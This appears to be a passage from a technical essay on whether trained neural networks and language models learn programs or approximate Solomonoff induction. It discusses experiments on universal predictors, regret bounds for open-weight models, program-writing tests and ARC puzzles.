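Routes consistent with a map must also meet two further conditions. If two routes reach the same intersection and have the same destination, the same continuations must be possible after both. If they reach different intersections, some continuation should usually be possible after one but not the other. The models often violated both conditions. The researchers reconstructed the map implied by a model's routes and found streets that don't exist and would have to pass over others.

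These errors mattered when a trip left the usual routes. For a model trained on shortest routes, random detours at about 1% of turns cut the share of valid trips from nearly 100% to under 70%. Models trained on random wandering did far better, so the failure comes at least partly from the data. They probably did better because their training data included many more unusual ways to reach each intersection.

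In a second study, Vafa and other colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on simulated orbits until it predicted planets' future positions very accurately. They then trained it a little further to output the force on a planet and searched for a short formula that matched its outputs. The formula bore little resemblance to Newton's law of gravity, and it changed when they used a different sample of solar systems.

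The model might still have learned a short procedure for orbits, something like Johannes Kepler's laws. Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them by a force, and his laws predict positions without calculating forces. But a model that had learned Newton's program would need very little new data to output the force, because the program calculates it at every step. The test is therefore evidence only against the model having learned Newton's program, which generated the data.

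### Two networks that draw the same picture

Two networks with identical outputs can differ greatly inside. Kumar, Clune, Lehman and Stanley (2025) compared networks that each draw a single picture, such as a skull. Each network receives the coordinates of a point and returns its colour. One set of networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolved pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The researchers then trained networks of the same design with stochastic gradient descent to reproduce these pictures almost exactly.

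The researchers drew each unit's activity at every point of the picture to see what it contributed. In the evolved skull network, the units showed recognisable and often symmetrical parts, and changing a single weight could open and close the mouth. The trained network's units showed irregular fragments, and changing a weight distorted the picture in ways that made little sense. They call the trained network's structure a "fractured entangled representation". A network that stores the left and right halves of a face separately needs more bits than one that stores one half and a rule for reflecting it.

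These networks are tiny, and each had only one picture to fit, so training didn't reward a rule that would work elsewhere. Large language models may be fractured in the same way, but that is a conjecture. Still, the experiment shows that a network can produce perfect output without a tidy procedure, and that the way a network was found affects its structure.

### Is deep learning a search for programs?

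Some researchers generalize from cases such as modular addition. They propose that deep learning as a whole succeeds because it searches for simple programs that explain the data, efficiently doing something like what Solomonoff induction does in theory. The idea is common at AI laboratories but far from accepted among machine learning researchers as a whole.

Part of the argument is that when researchers manage to interpret a network, they tend to find parts built from simpler parts. In a network that classifies photographs, Olah and colleagues (2020) found units for windows, wheels and car bodies that feed into a unit for whole cars. Earlier layers detect edges and curves, which later layers reuse to detect many kinds of object.

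Another part of the argument concerns the number of parameters. To approximate every function of $d$ inputs with error $\varepsilon$, a continuous method needs at least on the order of $\varepsilon^{-d/r}$ parameters, where $r$ measures how smooth the functions are. For 100 inputs, an error of 0.1 and $r = 2$, this is $10^{50}$. Real networks use far fewer, so the functions they learn must have special structure. Proponents think this structure is composition, meaning that the functions break down into simple steps. They cite theorems showing that some functions need only a few units in a deep network but exponentially many in a shallow one. However, these theorems mostly use specially constructed functions, and other kinds of structure could also reduce the number of parameters.

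Proponents add that a search for simple programs would explain why the same network can generalise when trained on real labels but only memorise random ones. Networks of different designs also often develop similar internal representations, which could mean they have found the same solution, though learning the statistics of the same data might also produce this similarity.

One objection to the hypothesis that training finds simple programs is that every neural network is already a program, and all networks of one design have equally long lists of weights. On this view, the hypothesis should be only that training finds simple *functions*. A table and a rotation procedure that give the same 12,769 answers are the same function, so they generalise equally well.

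Proponents reply that the "program" is the network's effective circuit, which lies between the weights and the function and is made of simple pieces that each depend on few inputs. They compare a network to a chip with a fixed grid of logic components that an engineer can configure. Every configuration file has the same length, but the circuits can be simple or complicated because a configuration may leave many components unused. The circuit matters because training changes the function only through the weights. Two networks that compute the same function have the same loss, but the next training step can move them in different directions.

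Nobody has yet defined this effective program precisely. Doing so is difficult because weights change continuously, whereas a program either contains an instruction or doesn't. In Nanda's network, for example, answers on the training data came partly from memory and partly from rotation for thousands of passes, and no single step turned one program into the other. Some proponents hope singular learning theory will provide a definition.

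Researchers can explain only a small part of what happens in most large networks. Proponents of the view that networks learn algorithms answer that a network may have structure that researchers can't yet read. In 2017, Jonas and Kording applied the methods of neuroscience to a microprocessor that ran old video games, for example by disabling single transistors to see which games stopped working. They learned little about how the chip processes information, even though it runs programs. On this view, the network trained on modular addition would be unusual only in being easy to read, because a single layer and strong weight decay forced its procedure into a simple form.

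This is a fair reply to anyone who treats failed searches as proof that no program exists. But it also makes the hypothesis harder to refute by looking inside networks, because a readable network counts in its favour and an unreadable one doesn't count against it.

**How training finds the program.** Universal search takes exponentially long, so a fast method must rely on more than a program's shortness. Proponents suggest that gradient descent builds a program step by step, passing through simpler programs to reach more complex ones. That would fit both the successes and the failures, such as networks memorising the cubic rule modulo 97 and Shaw and colleagues' networks not finding a general rule for parity. It would also mean that the learner prefers programs it can reach gradually, which differs from Solomonoff induction's preference for short programs. Critics add that the choice of architecture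 affects how well networks generalise, which it shouldn't do much if a universal preference for simplicity fully explained generalisation.

### Telling an algorithm from a compressed table

Any procedure for a finite set of inputs has an equivalent table, so correct answers on all 12,769 pairs can't show which one produced them. Comparing how their sizes grow with the task is more informative. When the modulus increases from 113 to 227, the full table grows from 87,100 bits to about 403,000. A network that stores ten numbers for each symbol needs about twice as many bits for those numbers. A program that calculates remainders needs only about one extra bit to state the larger modulus.

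Another test is to change an intermediate value. If the network uses the rotation procedure, turning the points that represent 50 by the angles for 5 should make it treat 50 as 55, so its answers should shift by 5 for all 113 numbers that can be added to 50. If it uses a lookup table, changing one entry would alter only one answer. If it uses a bag of heuristics, we would expect some answers to shift correctly and others to become wrong.

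Seiller formally defines an algorithm as a graph whose arrows stand for operations on some kind of data, independently of any machine. A program implements the algorithm if its steps correspond to these arrows and transform the represented data in the same way, so experiments on trained networks have to establish this correspondence. For modular addition, the data are points on circles and the operations are rotation and comparison. Nanda and colleagues identified both operations in the weights, but the correspondence is approximate. The five-frequency formula explains 95% of the variation in the network's scores, and 79 of the 512 units don't fit a single frequency well. To apply the definition to trained networks, we would also have to decide how much error to allow in an implementation.

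## Testing whether sequence models infer programs, 2024 to now

Nobody can yet read a large network's weights well enough to tell whether it has found a program. But if we know which programs produced the data, we can check whether the network's predictions match those of a mixture of programs. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind used data from known programs to both train and test networks.

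### Training on the output of random programs

In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) used the definition of Solomonoff's prior $M$ to generate data. $M$ describes the output of a universal machine on random input, so running random programs and collecting their output produces samples from $M$.

Suppose three quarters of the samples beginning with 01 continue with a 0. A network trained on these samples gets the lowest average log loss after 01 by giving 0 a probability of 3/4, which is also the mixture's prediction. The training data doesn't include the programs, and the network doesn't search for them when it predicts. If training succeeds, its weights already encode the predictions that such a search would produce.

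Real programs may run forever, so the researchers limited the program length to $L$, the number of steps to $s$ and the output to $n$ symbols:

$$M_{s,L,n}(x) = \sum_{p} 2^{-l(p)},$$

where the sum runs over the programs that print something beginning with $x$ within these limits. As the limits grow, this tends to $M$. The researchers prove that a network trained on enough samples would converge to the (rescaled) predictions of $M_{s,L,n}$, assuming that it can represent them and that training finds the right weights. They call these assumptions unrealistic.

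The programs in "Learning Universal Predictors" are written in BrainPhoque, a seven-instruction variant of a deliberately tiny programming language. The instructions move a pointer along a tape, raise or lower the number under it, jump, and copy the number to the output. Each program was limited to 1,000 steps, 200 memory cells, and 256 output symbols from an alphabet of 17. Most random programs print nothing of interest, but sampling from a different distribution made interesting ones 137 times as common. The prior stays universal as long as every program keeps a positive probability, much as in Sterkenburg's theorem on biased coins.

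The researchers trained transformers and four kinds of recurrent network, each in three sizes. Recurrent networks read a sequence one symbol at a time and carry a memory forward. Training ran for 500,000 steps of 128 sequences each, or 64 million sequences in all. Besides the random programs, the researchers used two easier sources of data.

In one of the paper's data sources, the probability of the next bit depends on the last few bits, and how many of them matter varies. Context-tree weighting is an exact Bayesian predictor for this source, and it averages over all possible patterns of dependence. The largest transformer and the largest LSTM, a type of recurrent network, both matched it on sequences of 256 bits. This is the clearest evidence in the paper that a network can learn to act as a mixture, because we know exactly what the right mixture predicts. But on sequences of 1,024 bits,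 the transformers failed, and the LSTMs did best.

The other source combined 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing a string. The largest transformer was clearly the most accurate at the training length, but transformers again failed on longer sequences.

Nobody can calculate the ideal predictions for the random programs, so the researchers compared the networks with an upper bound on the ideal loss. The bound was the length of the program that had produced each sequence, after they removed instructions that cancel each other out. All the networks had a lower loss than this, which is difficult to achieve without knowing the program, and larger networks did better. But the mixture also beats the bound, because it adds up the weights of all programs that print the sequence. A network could therefore beat the bound and still have a much higher loss than the mixture.

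The researchers also took the networks trained on random programs and tested them on the other two sources without further training. The LSTMs transferred best to the source with varying dependence. On the algorithmic tasks, the transformers' accuracy rose only a little. Random programs in a tiny language seldom do arithmetic, so even a perfect approximation of the prior over such programs might need many examples before it predicted well.

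Grau-Moya and colleagues don't claim that their networks are universal predictors, but they suggest that language models' ability to learn new tasks from a few examples may be a sign that they roughly approximate Solomonoff induction. If so, the models would have to learn this from ordinary text, rather than from the output of random programs used in these experiments.

### The claim that language models already do this

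In *Transformers as Approximations of Solomonoff Induction*, Young and Witbrock (2024) hypothesized that transformers approximate Solomonoff induction better than any other existing sequence prediction method, and discussed evidence for and against this. For the hypothesis to hold in more than a loose sense, a transformer's predictions would have to behave like an average over many programs, with more weight on shorter ones.

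Chedid shows that, under certain assumptions, the attention step in a transformer computes an average weighted by posterior probabilities. This resemblance to Bayesian prediction isn't enough to show that the whole model predicts that way, because the average may leave out information needed to predict the next symbol, and later layers may misuse the information it contains.

Young has since pointed out that the comparison leaves out training. Solomonoff induction starts afresh with every sequence, whereas a language model has already trained on trillions of words before it sees the first symbol of a new one. In his hierarchical version, which learns from a training set, the total excess loss on a collection of texts is at most the complexity of the process that generated them, so the average excess per text tends to zero as the collection grows. This version is a better ideal to compare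 language models with, but the result doesn't show that they come close to it.

Wan and Mei made a stronger claim in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025). They argued that lowering a language model's loss amounts to optimising program length. Their construction combines a trained model with an arithmetic code. For any text $x$, a program can contain the model's encoding of $x$ and the instructions for decoding it. There is one such program for each random seed $s$, and together they have the weight

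$$\overline M(x) = \sum_s 2^{-l(x,s)} \le M(x),$$

where $l(x,s)$ is the length of the program. The inequality holds because these are some of the programs that print $x$, and $M$ counts all of them. A model with a lower loss encodes $x$ in fewer bits, so $\overline M(x)$ rises towards $M(x)$.

The inequality also holds for bad models. For example, a model might give each of the first million binary digits of pi a probability of 1/2. Its programs need about a million bits, so $\overline M(x)$ is around $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. If a program for pi takes 3,000 bits, $M(x)$ is at least $2^{-3{,}000}$. A model with half the loss would multiply $\overline M(x)$ by $2^{500{,}000}$, but would still account for almost none of $M(x)$.

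In a later version of the paper, Mei and Wan state the missing assumption that $\overline M(x)$ is already close to $M(x)$ for the text read so far. Under that assumption, the model's next-symbol probabilities resemble Solomonoff's. But being within the same order of magnitude is not close enough. For example, if the model's programs had half the total weight and predicted a 1 with probability 0.9, while the other half predicted it with probability 0.1, the full mixture would predict it with probability 0.5.

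### What a low log loss implies

In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, Hector Zenil, Abicumaran Uthamacumaran and Luan Ozelim reject the stronger claim that these models estimate Solomonoff induction. They note that a model's average log loss is the entropy of the training data plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the data's distribution $P$ and the model's. Training can reduce only the divergence, so the best model reproduces $P$. This objective doesn't involve listing programs or giving a program of length $l$ the weight $2^{-l}$, both of which are part of Solomonoff induction.

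If people select the training data, they change the target. Let $w(x)$ be the rate at which they keep a text $x$. The best model is then

$$P_w(x) = \frac{w(x)P(x)}{\sum_y w(y)P(y)}.$$

For example, suppose "1, 2, 3, 4" continues with 5 in 90% of the documents where it appears and with something else in 10%. The best prediction gives 5 a probability of 90%. If an editor discards half of the documents that continue with 5, that probability drops to 45/55, or 82%. Each prediction is optimal for its own data under the same objective. Zenil and colleagues conclude that people who select data do part of the inductive work, which shouldn't be credited to the objective.

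They apply the same reasoning to computing power. More computation on a fixed problem brings the model closer to the same optimum. A larger network can represent more distributions, but the objective still doesn't rank them by program length.

On this view, Grau-Moya's networks approximate Solomonoff induction because their training data came from a program-weighted mixture, and a network trained with the same objective on web text would learn the statistics of that text. Zenil and colleagues accept that Wan and Mei's construction is valid but argue that its link to Solomonoff induction comes from the added coding machinery and the assumption about $\overline M$.

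They also consider good compression weak evidence that a model infers programs. *Language Modeling Is Compression* explains that any compressor can serve as a predictor, with Solomonoff's predictor as the ideal case. But an ordinary compressor may only exploit repeated phrases. A better test would use sequences that ordinary compressors shrink equally well but whose shortest programs differ in length.

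The argument about the objective is correct, but it supports a weaker claim than the paper's title. It describes the best model given unlimited data and no limits on the network. In practice, almost every long passage that a language model reads is new, so counting continuations in the training data can't determine the right prediction. The model's predictions therefore depend on how its architecture and training lead it to generalise from other passages, and the experiments on simplicity bias suggest that this generalisation favours simple functions to some extent. Zenil and colleagues agree that a network might learn a bounded version of Solomonoff induction, and deny only that the objective guarantees it.

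Their small experiment on this point is less convincing. They listed 11,250 binary mechanisms, such as repeating patterns, and chose 48 as targets. Each predictor saw the first 16 bits of a target's output and had to predict the next 64.

| Predictor | Bits predicted correctly | Targets recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | 54.4% | 0% |
| Context-tree weighting | 53.8% | 2.1% |
| Frequencies given the last eight bits | 57.1% | 12.5% |
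| Mixture weighted by program length | 65.4% | 10.4% |
| Mixture with equal weights | 74.8% | 16.7% |

The transformer trained only on those 16 bits, while both mixtures had a list that included the right answer. The mixture with equal weights also beat the one that favoured short programs. The experiment shows that having the right hypotheses on the list helps, but it does not support weighting them by length.

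### A bound of 3.32 bits

The paper's direct evidence on language models comes from a companion study by the same three researchers. They used a class of programs small enough to enumerate, so they could calculate the mixture exactly. The class contains 177,591 programs that print endless strings of the digits 0, 1 and 2. Some print one digit forever or repeat a block of two to five digits. The others use a fixed table to determine each digit from the previous one or two.

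Encoding a program takes $\log 3 = 1.58$ bits for each digit it has to specify, plus a few bits to identify its type.

| Program | Output | Length in bits | Prior weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Print 1 forever | 111111… | 3.58 | 10.2% |
| Repeat 01 | 010101… | 6.17 | 1.7% |
| Next digit from the last one | 012012… | 9.34 | 0.19% |
| Next digit from the last two | 011011… | 20.43 | 0.00009% |

Many programs print the same thing. The last program in the table, for instance, has the same output as an 8.34-bit program that repeats 011. Over 40 digits, the whole class produces only 3,945 different sequences.

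The researchers compared predictors with a simple frequency code, named after Krichevsky and Trofimov, that ignores the order of the digits. After $n$ digits, of which $n_a$ were equal to $a$, it gives $a$ the probability

$$\frac{n_a + 1/2}{n + 3/2}.$$

On 24 identical digits, these probabilities multiply to 1/49, a loss of 5.6 bits. Guessing with probability 1/3 each time would lose 38 bits.

Adding the frequency code to the mixture with a weight of 0.10 guarantees, by the regret bound, that the mixture uses at most $\log(1/0.10) = 3.32$ bits more than the code on any sequence of digits. A reference mixture built this way used up to 3.316 bits more. The test was whether language models would stay within the same limit.

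The panel was 26 trained models from five families that anyone can download, with 0.8 billion to 35 billion weights. All ran in compressed form, with weights rounded to an average of 1.9 to 8.5 bits, depending on the model. The researchers gave each model a string of digits with no instructions and recorded its probabilities for what came next. They discarded the probability assigned to anything other than 0, 1 or 2 (up to 83% for one model) and rescaled the rest.

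None of the models stayed within 3.32 bits of the frequency code. Each on its own worst string of 24 digits, the best model trailed the code by 4.5 bits, the median model by 36.5 and the worst by 128. The code loses at least 5.6 bits on any string of that length, so the median model must have lost at least 42 bits. That is more than guessing would have lost, so the model must have put high probabilities on digits that didn't come next.

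| Models | Bits behind the code (median) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 0.8 to 27 billion weights | 35 | 4–55 |
| Gemma 4, 2 to 31 billion | 92 | 39–125 |
| Qwen3.6, 35 billion, at several levels of rounding | 36 | 35–39 |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion, at several levels of rounding | 123 | 121–128 |
| Ministral 3, 14 billion, three stages of training | 6 | 5–7 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion, three stages of training | 7 | 7–8 |

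The last two rows compare a model trained only on text with versions later trained to follow instructions or to reason. This further training made almost no difference.

### How much the test can decide

The limit of 3.32 bits comes from giving the frequency code a weight of 0.10. Solomonoff's own prior might not meet it. If the shortest description of the frequency code took 100 bits on some universal machine, $M$ could trail the code by up to 100 bits without violating the regret bound for that machine. The median model is well within that bound. Zenil and colleagues acknowledge that a model might stay within a constant larger than 3.32.

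It therefore matters whether the gap stops growing. The researchers extended some of the tests to 256 digits. For the three models closest to the limit, the gap levelled off, staying between 6.7 and 8.3 bits for the Qwen3.5 model with 27 billion weights, 7.2 and 7.7 for the Qwen3 model, and 12.0 and 13.1 for Ministral. A mixture that gave the frequency code a weight between $2^{-7}$ and $2^{-13}$ would behave similarly. For three other models, the gap kept growing, by roughly 20% to 50% with each doubling of the length. It might still level off in longer sequences, but it shows no sign of doing so within 256 digits.

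The results are mixed, and more favourable to some models than the headline figures indicate. Still, having a bounded gap to one simple code is a much weaker property than having a bounded gap to every computable predictor, as Solomonoff induction does.

The study includes a small network trained by log loss on samples from the 177,591 programs. It trailed the frequency code by 112.4 bits and was still losing 5.1 bits per digit. Zenil and colleagues treat this as the behaviour of a predictor without the guarantee. But a mixture of those programs alone would do even worse, because they are all deterministic and a random string that none of them prints would get probability zero and an infinite loss. The reference mixture stays close to the frequency code because it contains that code, which the network's training data apparently did not.

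Another test was whether any weighted mixture of the 177,591 programs could produce the language models' predictions. No mixture could in 80 of 91 runs, and the other 11 were too noisy to tell. This rules out little, because Solomonoff's prior would fail too. It includes far more programs, so it gives some probability to sequences that none of these 177,591 prints.

The researchers then tested whether the models' loss was higher on sequences with longer programs, as it would be for a length-weighted mixture. On their scale, 0 stands for the mixture and 1 for the frequency code. As model size increased, the Qwen3.5 scores fell from 1.42 to 0.08, while the Gemma scores rose from 0.70 to 1.63, away from the mixture. When the researchers put a space after every digit, the Qwen3.5 trend disappeared for models up to 9 billion weights, and one Gemma model went from 2.47 to −1.74. They concluded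 that they couldn't establish any effect of size.

The other results may also be sensitive to formatting, as this one is to spaces, since they all depend on one way of writing the digits. The three models whose gap levelled off were the ones with the most discarded probability. A string of digits at the start of a document is an odd input for a model trained on human text, and even an ideal predictor trained on such text might consider a phone number more likely than a random string.

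The models are also small by current standards. Rounding their weights probably didn't cause the gaps, since the results hardly changed between 1.9 and 8.5 bits per weight, though nobody tested the unrounded versions. The programs are tiny too, so a model that does badly on three-digit patterns could still have learned longer procedures that are common in text. Finally, instead of ordinary language models, the paper recommends methods that estimate complexity by running large numbers of small programs, and Zenil helped develop those methods. That is no reason to dismiss the measurements, but an independent replication would help.

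### Changing the inputs and keeping the rule

Some of these difficulties go away if the experimenter controls both the rule and the inputs. *From Distributions to Programs* (Sakabe, Abrahão and colleagues, 2025) proposes an Algorithmic Inference Benchmark that does this with the 256 elementary cellular automata. A learner sees pairs of rows, where a fixed rule turns the first row into the second. The experimenter then keeps the rule but changes how the first rows are drawn. If accuracy drops sharply, the learner was probably relying on the statistics of the old rows.

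Rule 90, for example, sets a cell to 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1. If 10% of the cells in the training rows are 1s, placed at random, both neighbours are 1 in only 1% of cases. A learner that sets a cell to 1 if at least one neighbour is 1 is therefore right 99% of the time. On rows where half the cells are 1s, it is wrong a quarter of the time, while a learner that has found the actual rule makes no errors.

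Accuracy can also drop because the training data is incomplete. If the training rows never contain three 1s together, the data doesn't determine what the rule does with them, and a learner can only guess. The benchmark would have to check that every case appears in training.

The proposal measures a dataset's statistical difficulty by how uncertain short blocks of the second row remain, given blocks of the first, and its algorithmic difficulty by the estimated complexity of the rule's eight-bit table. Differences in $K$ between eight-bit strings depend almost entirely on the choice of machine, so the algorithmic measure may not mean much until the benchmark includes larger rules. Sakabe and colleagues describe the work as conceptual and report no results.

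### Asking for the program itself

In the KoLMogorov Test, which Yoran, Zheng and colleagues published in 2025, a language model receives a sequence and has to write the shortest program that prints it. Researchers therefore don't have to infer a program from the model's predictions, and a lucky guess about the next symbol doesn't help the model. Running the program shows whether it prints the sequence. If it does, its length is an upper bound on the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity, up to a constant that depends on the programming language.

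The sequences came from recorded sound, text and DNA, and from random programs. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights, two leading models of 2024, did poorly on all of them. The researchers also trained their own models on pairs of random programs and their outputs. These models compressed new outputs of random programs better than earlier methods, but the improvement hardly carried over to real data. These scores are too old to apply to current systems. The lack of transfer is more interesting, because Grau-Moya's transformers had also gained little on tasks outside their training data.

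A program in this test may be long because the data is hard to compress or because the model failed to find a shorter program. For most real recordings, nobody knows the length of the shortest program, and much of that program would have to store noise. Sequences generated by random programs are more informative because the length of the generating program gives the model a target.

A network can also write programs that describe distributions. In *From Data to Program*, Klüttermann, Ding and Akoglu (2026) trained a network called PRODiGI on artificial tables of numbers and the programs that generated them. Given a new table, PRODiGI chooses one of several hundred templates (786 in one configuration), such as a mixture of a certain number of bell curves, and fills in all the template's numbers at once. The finished program can generate new rows, or calculate how probable a given row is, without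 the network. If the fit is poor, the user adjusts the numbers in the program without changing the network.

PRODiGI outputs an explicit program in a very restricted language. The language's templates can express a correlation between two columns, but not the digits of pi. So a system that writes programs may still learn only distributions if its language can express only distributions.

### ARC puzzles

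The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet introduced in 2019, tests whether a solver can find a rule from very few examples. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A rule, such as filling every closed shape with red, turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new grid.

In *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025), Liao and Gu tried to solve these puzzles by minimising description length alone. Their network has only about 76,000 weights. For each puzzle, it starts from random weights and trains only on that puzzle's grids, excluding the missing answer. Training minimises the number of bits needed to reproduce the grids, using a variational code like the one Hinton and van Camp introduced. The network also generates a grid in place of the missing one, which is taken as its answer.

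The method solved 20% of the puzzles in the public evaluation set, taking about 20 minutes per puzzle on an ordinary graphics card. A random answer would almost never be right, so minimising description length did find some of the rules from a handful of examples. But the researchers had built knowledge into the design, for instance that colours are interchangeable and that a rule often still works when the grid is rotated. Rules that suit this design have shorter codes, so the design is again a choice of description language.

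Large pretrained systems now do far better on the original puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation verified a score of 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 (*Claude Opus 5*, July 2026). In ARC-AGI-3, a newer version, the solver explores interactive environments without instructions, and scores depend heavily on the software around the network. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the foundation reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its context.

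If ARC tests whether a system can find rules from few examples, then these systems often can. But their scores don't show that they prefer short programs, because ARC counts only correct answers. A solver could reach those through a short rule, a long list of known puzzle types, or many attempts checked against the examples.

### Predicting and running programs

The gap between the two ARC-AGI-3 scores shows why we have to specify what we are testing. A network that predicts the next symbol does a fixed amount of computation per symbol, but a system that contains the same network may also write a program, run it, compare the output with the data and try again.

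A regret test on a model's probabilities and the KoLMogorov Test can give opposite results on the same sequence. After a thousand binary digits of pi, a language model might give each possible next digit a probability of about 1/2, because it can't calculate the next one in a single pass. It would then fail the regret test. The same model might pass the KoLMogorov Test by recognising the sequence and writing a short program for pi that prints the next million digits correctly. Zenil and colleagues accept that their measurements don't apply to systems that use a language model as one component. They classify Claude Fable and GPT-6 Astra as such systems, though they didn't test either.

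Explicit programs also have the advantage that we can see where they disagree. In another experiment with the 48 binary mechanisms, Zenil and colleagues started from eight known bits and ran 14 rounds of learning. One learner extended the sequence with its own predictions and treated them as data. It stayed consistent with everything it had accepted, but predicted only 53.8% of later bits correctly and recovered just one of the 48 mechanisms. When the learner instead received the true value of a randomly chosen bit in each round, it recovered 87.5% of them. When it received the bit on which its candidate programs disagreed most, it recovered all 48, after about five rounds on average.
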